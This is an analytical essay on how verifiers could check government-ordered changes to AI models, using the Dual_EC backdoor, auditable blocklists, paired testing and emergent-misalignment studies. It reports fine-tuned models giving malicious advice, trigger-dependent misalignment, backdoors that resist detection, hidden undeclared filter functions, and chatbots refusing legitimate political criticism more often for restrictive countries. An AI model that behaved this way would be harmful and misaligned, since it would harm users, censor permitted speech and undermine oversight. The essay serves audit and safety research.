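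Everyone could inspect P and Q, but inspection could not reveal whether anyone knew the number d for which P = dQ. On the curves in the standard, such a d exists for every possible pair of points. An honest designer might pick both points at random, while a dishonest one could pick Q, choose a secret d at random, and publish dQ as P. Both methods produce equally random points, so no test of the points can show which method was used.

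Kostyuk and Landau (2022) explain in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that calculating d from the points is computationally infeasible. Even a verifier who managed it would not learn whether the NSA had known d all along. The backdoor consisted of somebody's knowledge of d, so an honest designer could have produced an identical standard.

In such a case, a verifier needs evidence of how the designer chose the points, which a public procedure can supply. The designer publishes a starting value, called a seed, and puts it through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number that nobody can steer towards a chosen result. If that number is the first coordinate of a point on the curve, the point becomes Q. If not, a fixed rule gives the next number to try. Anyone can repeat the calculation. To give Q a known relation to P, a dishonest designer would have to find a seed that led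 to exactly the right point, which is infeasible.

NIST's standard contained a procedure of this kind, but it seems that nobody ever used it, according to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, a presentation by NIST's John Kelsey. Felten thought NIST could easily have held a public "ceremony" to generate new points, which would have removed both the possibility and the appearance of a backdoor.

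A reproducible calculation doesn't help much if somebody can choose the seed freely. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends several elliptic curves that the NSA generated from seeds by a known procedure, and NIST has confirmed that the seeds produce those curves. But nobody explained where the seeds came from. Felten pointed out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until it found a curve it could break. NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried.

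There is no evidence that the NSA did this, and Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and one of the seven reviewers, reported that most experts believe the curves have no backdoor. Trying many seeds would not have worked for Dual EC's points, because the chance of hitting a point with a known d is negligible. Only a seed from a source nobody controlled, such as a public random draw, would have removed the doubt about the curves.

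### What NIST's reviewers found

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor in Dual EC. NIST promptly advised everyone to stop using it. More than 50 government-validated products or components included it, and some versions of a cryptographic library from the company RSA used it by default. The seven outside experts each reported separately in mid-2014. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and the cryptographer Ron Rivest thought it almost certain, but Lipner saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to undermine the algorithm.

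The experts found that the warnings had come early. In October 2004 NIST staff asked where the points came from and, according to Preneel, learned that the NSA had given instructions not to discuss it. By 2005 members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard, including NIST, knew that whoever chose the points could build in a backdoor. The Canadian company Certicom had filed a patent application describing the backdoor. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's outputs were slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified it. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and also made the backdoor impractical to use, but the NSA argued that no fix was necessary.

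NIST kept Dual EC anyway because it believed that a backdoor was unlikely and because the Defense Department was already using the method. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier raised the problem in a magazine column in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. The mathematics made such evidence almost impossible to obtain. NIST staff later told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

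The standard let users generate their own points, but this was a poor remedy. The text discouraged it, and a product had to include the original points to obtain government validation. A vendor that built in its own points could also keep the secret d for itself. Felten preferred to change the algorithm so that the generator passed its output through a one-way function before releasing it. Nobody could then recover the point sQ, so neither the government nor the vendor could use a backdoor of this kind.

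Outsiders had found the weakness without classified material, but NIST failed to act on it. In its own analysis, NIST blamed misplaced trust in the NSA, a closed drafting committee that discounted outside criticism, and poor records. NIST had no elliptic curve expert on staff at the time, so it deferred to the NSA, which had supplied the algorithm. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could keep taking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when warranted.

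The reviewers could not establish everybody's intentions, and they disagreed about how much they had seen. Vint Cerf of Google described completely open access to any documents they requested. Preneel wrote that they had no access to the source documents, and Ellen Richey of Visa wrote that they had reviewed no originals apart from legal texts. NIST's correspondence with the NSA was still awaiting the NSA's clearance. Preneel judged NIST negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit.

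### From ciphers to models

For a mandated change to an AI model, a verifier can ask the question that NIST failed to ask, which is whether the developer could comply using material of known origin instead of what the government supplies. Suppose the government gives the developer a classifier, or 500 of the 5,000 training examples about home addresses, and declines to explain where they came from. Asking that question may be quicker than looking for a covert function, since a verifier could spend months looking and find none.

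Making choices publicly and reproducibly would partly work for AI models too. Fine-tuning involves arbitrary choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a dishonest developer could try many options and keep the one that suited it. A public draw could settle these choices, just as it could settle the seed for a curve. A hash function can also choose the point for Dual EC, because any random point will do. Training examples can't be drawn at random from all possible text, because their content is what teaches the model to refuse, so somebody has to select them and somebody else has to judge the selection.

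The biggest difference is that a cipher has a short and exact specification. The eight tables of DES contain 8 × 64 × 4 = 2,048 bits. Each key and message has exactly one correct result, so a single wrong bit proves that a device does not implement the standard. The aim is also exact, since a sound cipher should have no attack faster than trying every key. This is why Biham and colleagues could report progress against Skipjack as a number of rounds.

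No document specifies the right answer to every request a large language model might receive, so an unexpected answer does not by itself prove a fault. Skipjack was also, in the words of Brickell and colleagues, "designed to be evaluatable", from building blocks that specialists had studied for decades. Training a language model produces billions of weights that work, but nobody arranges them to be easy to inspect.

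Cryptographers who distrusted Dual EC knew which two points to worry about and could switch to one of the three other methods in the same standard. Someone verifying a fine-tuned model can't narrow their suspicion to a few numbers, and researchers have proved mathematically that models can also contain backdoors that no feasible examination will find.

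## Checking a filter placed around the model

A developer that has to stop its chatbot from compiling private addresses can leave the weights alone and put a filter between the model and its users. This makes the verifier's job much easier. The verifier can start by comparing the weight files from before and after the order. If they are identical, any change in behaviour must come from the system around the model, which has far fewer parts to inspect.

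A filter is also a separate component, so the verifier can switch it off and run an exact test that fine-tuning does not permit. The verifier sends the same 1,000 requests through the system with and without the filter, fixing the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. If the filter only blocks, each request should produce either a refusal or exactly the same answer as it does without the filter. An altered answer means that the filter, or something that came with it, does more than block. Hardware alone can cause small differences, so the verifier should first run the unfiltered system twice to see how often that happens.

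The system can also log the filter's decisions. A useful log records the request, the verdict, the list entry or score behind it, and what the user received. With this, the verifier can count blocks in real use instead of estimating them from invented requests. Since the developer writes the log, the verifier should resend a sample of the logged requests and check that the filter's verdicts match the log.

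All of this requires the developer's help, because an outsider with only query access can't remove the filter. The verifier also needs separate evidence, such as an attestation, that the filter it examined is the one the public gets.

### What someone could hide in a filter

Suppose the government gives the developer a list of 50,000 people, including judges and stalking victims, whose addresses the chatbot must never reveal. Somebody adds 20 shell companies whose registered addresses would lead reporters to a minister. The filter still operates the way the developer declared, but it now also hides these companies' addresses, which nobody declared. A verifier who can't see the list would have to guess the companies' names to find them.

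A filter that recognises a forbidden request could also report the user to the police. Comparing answers wouldn't reveal the reporting, because they would look the same either way. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) treats blocking and reporting as separate purposes, and describes a blocking filter that reveals its result only to the user's own device. A chatbot on the developer's servers can't offer that protection, because the developer receives every request in readable form. The verifier therefore has to read the filter's code, watch what it sends over the network, and find out who receives the logs, since the log that helps the verifier count blocks also records who asked forbidden questions.

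The developer might also declare a visible block but quietly make some answers worse. For example, the filter could pass questions about property records to a weaker model, or add a hidden instruction to answer vaguely. A user who sees a refusal can complain or look elsewhere, but one who gets a poor answer will probably assume the model lacks the information. The Fable 5 classifier avoids this by notifying users.

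Without a notice, an outsider has to detect the filter's effect statistically. Suppose the filter lowers the share of correct answers on some topic from 80 to 70 per cent. An outsider would have to ask each version of the system about 290 different questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A verifier who can switch the filter off could use the exact comparison to find altered answers much sooner.

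### A secret list

If the verifier may read the list, looking for extra entries is fairly easy. But some lists have to stay secret. For example, publishing the names of 50,000 people who need protection could endanger them. Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem with known images of child sexual abuse. Online services compare perceptual hashes of these images with perceptual hashes of what their users upload. A perceptual hash should stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits an image.

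Kulshrestha and Mayer explored in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* how to do this matching when encryption prevents the service from seeing what users send. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *We Built a CSAM System Like Apple's* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), they later warned that a service using their system could swap in any other database without its users knowing.

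Apple announced a system of this type in August 2021, for photos that users store in iCloud. The hashes would come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. Each phone would hash its user's photos, and a cryptographic protocol would compare the results with Apple's list. Once enough photos matched, Apple's staff could decrypt and review them. The user wouldn't learn whether any photos had matched. Apple would publish a cryptographic commitment to the list, but this wouldn't show what was on it.

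Boston University cryptographers Canetti and Kaptchuk pointed out in *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* that not even NCMEC could have checked whether Apple was using only NCMEC's hashes. Apple was supposed to store the hashes in a table and fill each empty slot with a random point on an elliptic curve. An auditor could not tell a random point from one that encoded the hash of an extra image. The points in Dual EC had the same problem, and the same remedy, deriving the points from a seed by a fixed procedure, should work for the filler here.

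Canetti and Kaptchuk also suggested that Apple give a zero-knowledge proof that its list matched NCMEC's, and that phones not take part without one. Checking NCMEC's choices is harder, because no algorithm defines which images are illegal. As a partial check, they proposed that NCMEC prove that a classifier for sexually explicit images flags everything on the list. If the classifier were accurate, this would keep out a photo of a protest but not lawful pornography. For the address list, the government could prove that every entry matches a person in the population register. That would exclude the shell companies, as long as the government, which keeps the register, hadn't added invented people to it.

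### Three protocols for public verification

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, sort criticisms of such systems into distrust of the list and distrust of the software. They offer three cryptographic protocols that let the public check some of what it would otherwise have to trust.

With the first protocol, the service can prove that outside groups have approved the list. In the address case, a data protection authority, a victims' charity and a press association might each examine the 50,000 entries. Each group could record its approval by signing a commitment to the list. If anyone then adds a shell company, the list no longer matches the signed commitment. The public can learn which groups approved the list without seeing the names on it.

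Valid signatures do not prove that the groups checked carefully or independently. The groups may have relied on the same government file, colluded, or signed under government orders. Apple later said it would use only images held by at least two child protection organisations, which protects against one dishonest organisation but not two. A verifier worried about the state would want certifiers that answer to different governments.

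The second protocol lets the service prove that a particular lawful item is not on the list, without revealing the rest. A newspaper could ask for proof that the filter doesn't list its publisher. For that one item, the proof would be stronger evidence than any number of signatures, because it does not depend on the certifiers' honesty. But somebody has to think of the item first, and reporters can't ask about a shell company they have never heard of. If the list contains protected people, anyone who asks about a name and gets no proof can infer that the name is on the list, so the service would have to limit who may ask about whom.

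The third protocol eventually notifies users whose content produced a false match. This matters most for a system like Apple's, where users would not otherwise find out. When a system visibly blocks content, the user already knows that something happened, though not always why. Extra entries tend to cause matches that an honest reviewer would reject, so the notices could reveal some of these entries. But the notices would come only after someone had examined the user's content. If whoever planted an entry also decided which matches were false, the user might never get a notice.

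Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. They also say technology alone can't fully resolve either kind of distrust.

### Google's auditable blocklist

Thomas and colleagues, who work at Google, combine certification with a public record in one design and measure what it costs. It works as follows:

1. Organisations called curators hash the items they consider harmful, and sign each hash.
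2. The company that runs the filter chooses which hashes to use, for instance only those that several curators have signed. It scrambles them with a secret number B and sends them to every device, along with the encrypted signatures.
3. The company reduces the whole list to a single hash and adds it to a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Each device checks its copy of the list against the log.
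4. To look up an item with hash h, a device picks a random number A and sends hᴬ. The company raises this to the power B and sends it back. The device then removes A, which leaves hᴮ, and looks for the matching entry in its copy of the list. The company learns neither the item nor the result.
5. If there is a match, the device decrypts the signatures and checks them. If any are invalid, it treats the item as harmless.

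An extra entry therefore has no effect without a curator's signature. A user who disputes a block can publish the item and the signatures, which proves who listed it but also reveals that the user had it. Anyone can use the log to check whether the company gives different people different lists or switches back and forth between lists. An auditor with special access can also recalculate the entire list from the original items.

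The storage and computing requirements are small. An entry with one curator's signature takes 98 bytes, so a million entries need about 98 megabytes. Each further signature adds 64 bytes. A lookup took 169 microseconds of computing on a Pixel 6 Pro phone and 76 on the server, or about a quarter of a millisecond in total before network delays. Thomas and colleagues also tested a version for lists too big to store on a phone. It needed 1.4 seconds of server time per lookup for about 870,000 entries, which is too slow for messaging. A chatbot developer already sees the requests, so it could leave out the private lookup and keep the signatures and the log.

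The design uses ordinary cryptographic hashes, which change completely if the input changes at all. False matches are practically impossible, but the filter misses a misspelt name. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but researchers have shown that attackers can construct different images with the same hash.

Thomas and colleagues concede they can't stop curators from listing harmless items. They assume that a dishonest curator would at least not want to get caught. This seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a curator that acts on a state's orders and knows the state will shield it. The public log would still help, because it shows that the list changed and when.

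Even a certified list doesn't make the rest of the system safe. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk found a leak in Apple's proposal that, as far as they knew, nobody had publicly discussed in years of criticism. Apple's storage system encrypts identical photos identically, so it can keep only one copy. Suppose Alice sends Bob a photo that is on the list, and both store it. If Bob then reaches the threshold, Apple can decrypt his copy and see that Alice has the same photo, even though she is still below the threshold. The security proof for the matching protocol, which hardly anyone had questioned, didn't cover storage. Similarly, a verifier who examines a chatbot's filter also has to examine where its logs go and how other components use its results.

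Canetti and colleagues also designed a stricter version, in which Apple can search only for hashes that NCMEC has designated, and a judge must approve before Apple decrypts anything. NCMEC still chooses the images in this version.

### When the filter is a classifier

The address order forbids a kind of request that people can word in endless ways, and a list can contain only wordings somebody has already thought of, so the developer would probably need a classifier. Thomas and colleagues limit their design to known content for this reason. They note that detecting new content often takes classifiers, near-duplicate matching or manual review, all of which need access to the content or extra safeguards against false positives.

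A classifier's rule is spread across its weights, so it has no entries to certify, and the only general way to learn whether it blocks a request is to run it. The developer can publish a commitment to the weights and to the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. Outside groups could sign the commitment, but they would be vouching only for the tests they had run. They could also read and approve the labelled examples from which the classifier learned, but those examples don't determine what it does with any other request. Proof that it allows a given sentence would not cover the same sentence with one word changed.

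The verifier therefore has to measure how often the classifier is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it blocks. Even a low rate can mean that most blocked requests are benign, because benign requests far outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose the chatbot receives 1 million requests a day, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 benign ones. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the classifier blocks 9,990 benign requests. Even if it also catches all 1,000 harmful ones, 9,990 of the 10,990 blocked requests are benign, or about 91 per cent. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, f the false-positive rate and t the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, then:

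Benign share of blocked requests = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp]

| False-positive rate | Benign requests blocked per day | Benign share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9% |

A developer could truthfully report that 99 per cent of benign requests get through even when nine in ten blocks are mistakes, so an order that sets a limit should say which figure it means. The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on the mix of test requests. If a verifier tested the same classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, the classifier would block about 10 of the benign ones, and only 1 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. If the benign test requests are typical, the false-positive rate carries over to real use, but the share of blocks that are mistakes doesn't.

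The verifier needs real requests to measure that share. The developer can run the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, and log what it would have blocked. If the old filter runs alongside it, the verifier can also see which blocks are new. A comparison like this could have supplied the missing figure for how much the Fable 5 classifier increased the blocking of benign requests.

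People then have to read a sample of the logged requests and decide which were benign. If about 91 per cent of the blocked requests are benign, a random sample of 400 gives the share to within roughly 3 percentage points. The verifier should mix in requests that the classifier allowed, so that the readers don't know the verdict, and have two people judge each request separately. Some cases will remain arguable, such as a request for the address of a dentist who works from home. The readers will see what users typed, and removing names would remove information they need to judge the requests, so they may have to work on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality.

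Harmful requests that the classifier misses are much harder to find by sampling. If it catches 900 of the 1,000, the other 100 are among roughly 989,000 allowed requests, and a random sample of 1,000 allowed requests would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The verifier would do better to write harmful requests deliberately, or to sample mainly from requests that scored just below the threshold. Neither method would reliably reveal a covert function, because classifiers can themselves be backdoored.

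## Testing behaviour before and after the change

In paired testing, a verifier sends the same prompts to the original model and the changed model and compares the answers. This method can be used to check fine-tuning, which can't be switched off like a filter because its effects are spread throughout the weights. Paired testing requires only query access, as long as the developer keeps the original model running.

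### How a paired test works

Both models need the same system prompt, filter and settings, or some differences in their answers will come from those. In the address case, the verifier would write three sets of prompts: requests that the order forbids, permitted requests that resemble them, and ordinary requests on other subjects. To allow for chance variation in wording, the verifier sends every prompt several times and also compares the original model with itself. The verifier should hide which model wrote each answer from the people or programs that grade them.

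The verifier then sorts the differences into declared and undeclared. Refusals to find a private person's home are declared, and all other differences are undeclared. The answers alone can't show whether anyone intended an undeclared difference.

Pairing also makes the statistics more sensitive. Suppose the verifier sends the same 1,000 permitted requests to each model, and the original refuses 20 while the changed model refuses 45. If these were two separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 600 tries. But the verifier knows which requests switched. Say the changed model refuses 30 that the original answered, and answers 5 that the original refused. If the change had no effect, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 45,000 tries.

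A verifier who checks many topics will also find some differences by chance. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each topic, checking 100 topics would produce about five false alarms even if the two models were identical. So a difference found in the first round is only a lead, and the verifier has to test it again on new prompts.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the model passes all n, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

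A backdoor can stay within any such limit. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible sequences of eight tokens. If one specific sequence triggers the backdoor, a verifier who tried a billion sequences a second would need about 10²¹ years to try them all.

Paired tests are much more likely to catch a covert function that responds to a subject. Suppose the changed model treats opposition donors differently, and 1 request in 2,000 concerns such a donor. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include no such request about 61 per cent of the time, but a verifier who suspected the subject could write 1,000 prompts about donors in a day or two. It is hard to know which subjects to suspect. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a narrow change often affects subjects that are not close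 to it.

### How narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

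*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. All of the incorrect sets and none of the correct ones caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

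Wang and colleagues explain the spread by the characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes the rewarded answers more probable, but the same character also gives bad answers about money. Their main evidence comes from comparing the models' internals. Other researchers stress the intentions that the examples imply, or properties of the training process, and nobody has settled the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment. A developer probably can't count on a different schedule to avoid the problem.

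The size of the effect varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six fine-tuned models showed significant misalignment, at 18 per cent. The training data for those six also included ordinary chat, which seems to have suppressed the effect.

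In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison, with eight open models and 13 training sets. Their design is close to what a verifier needs. They gave each model up to 3,202 test items before and after fine-tuning. The items covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out the subject of the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

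The study scored each change as a share of the largest increase in misbehaviour still possible. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen's may be low because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Each result comes from a single training run and was graded by other language models.

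The control models, which scored near zero, are the better guide to the effects of an honest mandate. The 5,000 address examples contain refusals and correct answers rather than sabotage, so they probably won't turn the chatbot malicious. They are more likely to have a milder effect, where changing what the chatbot refuses on one subject also changes what it refuses on others.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, measured this in the opposite direction, by training models to stop refusing harmful requests on one subject. A government might order such a change for its own cybersecurity work, for example. They used machine unlearning on a small open model, Mistral-7B, with these results:

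| Subject of the request | Refused by the original model | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

Removing the model's refusals about safety also cut its refusals about bias and privacy by more than half. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point, so a verifier relying on that test would have noticed almost nothing. Adding examples of proper refusals from the other subjects restored some of these refusals, but those about bias recovered only to 56.5 per cent.

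### When the standard questions miss the damage

Most studies of emergent misalignment report the share of bad answers to a short list of questions, often the eight that Betley's team used. Domingues and colleagues found that this share is a fairly good measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, but not of how it has changed. When two models had identical scores on the eight questions, their largest difference on any one kind of misbehaviour was typically 0.28 on the paper's scale. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged zero on the short list, although discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18. A verifier should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of behaviour, just as the Chinese standard would need a separate limit for each topic.

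A test can also miss the damage because its prompts don't resemble the training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip.

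They found a larger gap with insecure code. They trained GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 on data that was 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, at most 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as a piece of Python text, the rates rose to 22.3 and 31.2 per cent.

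This result casts doubt on a reassuring finding by Wang and colleagues. They took a model that had been trained on insecure code and almost eliminated its misalignment by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code. They tested the recovery with prompts that contained no special cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained models of the same kind on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and prompts with a hint of code could still bring the misalignment back.

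These triggers arose unintentionally because the bad examples shared a feature that the good ones lacked, so the models learned to misbehave only where that feature appeared. A verifier who has read the 5,000 address examples can look for such features and put them into the test prompts, while someone with only query access would have to guess them. For instance, if the refusals all follow questions that give a full name and a town, the verifier should ask about medicine and history in prompts that also contain a name and a town.

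### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

The best-known claim that a political requirement damaged an unrelated skill comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It ran the weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

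CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 variants of the system prompt, which added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". It ran each combination five times, producing 250 answers per variant and 30,250 in total. Another language model graded the security of the code. Without any added phrase, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points.

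To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a test needs about this many answers for each prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

With 250, the chance falls to about 59 per cent. The published gap would still pass the usual test of significance, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But there were 120 variants to compare with the baseline, and about six should pass that test even if no phrase had any effect. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Pooling all the variants that mention any of these would give much larger samples, so the general finding may be sounder than the Tibet figure. However, the company published a vulnerability rate for only one variant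 and did not name the statistical test it used.

The grading adds more uncertainty. The grader agreed with a human on 91 per cent of 85 sample answers, so its error rate was about as large as the gap. If it made the same errors with every prompt, they would only make a real gap look smaller. But if code written for a Tibetan client mentioned Tibet, the grader could have judged it more harshly for that reason.

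Even if the effect is real, the study can't show that a government order caused it. It compared different prompts to one model, with no version of DeepSeek-R1 from before any political training as a baseline. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese rules on "core socialist values" may have taught it to associate certain names with bad behaviour, an example of emergent misalignment. The model could also have learned these associations from its original training text.

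Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports an earlier result from the company's tests, in which code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it otherwise would have had. Many governments besides China's oppose that group, so the broader explanation may be that the model writes worse code for anyone its training text describes with hostility.

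CrowdStrike also sells security products, and its post ends with an offer of a free trial. The company benefits if customers think AI programming tools are dangerous. That is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports no noticeable difference between two of the phrases and a control, tested on 20 tasks with five repeats. Simpler yes-or-no questions about specific flaws made no difference either. But 100 answers per phrase give only about a 28 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one for Tibet, so this result is weak evidence that there is no effect. gersonkroiz also warns that the original post left out many details and that the team had no background in security.

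To test the mandated change, a verifier would need four sets of answers, from the original and the changed model, each with and without the mention of Tibet. If the gap in the rate of vulnerable code between the two prompts is wider in the changed model, the change widened it. This takes more data, because chance affects all four rates. If the original model wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with either prompt, and the changed model behaved as DeepSeek-R1 did, the verifier would need about 770 answers in each set, or roughly 3,100 in total.

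The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for DeepSeek-R1 concerns censorship, not code. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored far fewer of them, but because the prompts were selected for R1's censorship, almost any other model would have censored fewer too. A fair test would choose prompts without regard to either model's answers.

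### Criticism of governments

Chatbots can also reflect a government's restrictions when no order is known to exist. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes tests of ten models from six companies. The board reviews content decisions at Meta, which funds it through an irrevocable trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's. In March 2026 the researchers gave each model seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising those in power, and the other five, including Chile and the United Kingdom, do not. With five repeats, they collected 13,524 answers.

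They sent the requests in English from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters. The models refused requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14 per cent of the time for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27, largely because there were only ten places. The grading was more reliable than in the DeepSeek study, since a refusal is easier to recognise than a security flaw. The automatic grader agreed with people on 97 per cent of 390 answers.

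The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap also depended on the task. The models refused 41 per cent of requests for an opinion on a government for both groups of places. They refused nearly all requests that involved violence, again with little difference between the groups.

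Taiwan doesn't fit the legal explanation. It has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, against 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. The models may have been reacting to the political sensitivity of the subject rather than to local law. The figures for some other models are less clear because the Oversight Board's table for Taiwan contradicts its text. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash refused a quarter of the requests according to the table, but none according to the text. Swapping the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek models makes the numbers agree.

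The models' explanations did not help establish why they behaved as they did. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against the Turkish president, saying it did not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but wrote one against President Trump every time. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king. That answer does not prove that the developer had followed a Thai order, because a model can give a plausible reason that had no part in its behaviour.

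The Oversight Board could not determine the cause and lists biased training data, later training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. A government can affect a model without giving an order, because the model learns from text that the government has censored or published. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, of models trained on text under government influence. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

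A paired test can separate the effect of an order from this kind of background influence. If a model refuses 59 per cent of requests for critical flyers after a mandated change and refused 58 per cent before, the change is not the main cause. If it refused 16 per cent before, the verifier has found a large undeclared difference, which the developer should have to explain.

### Searching for differences automatically

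All these tests look for problems that somebody has already thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences that nobody had thought of, using only the models' answers. Both models answered 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. In the simpler method, another language model describes how each pair of answers differs. A program groups similar descriptions, and a language model condenses each group into a hypothesis, such as "the changed model uses more tables". The second method passes the answers through a separate model and compares which of its internal features each model's answers activate.

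The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They recorded how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it came from the model the hypothesis predicted. Without this step, a verifier could easily mistake a chance pattern in the first 1,000 answers for a real difference.

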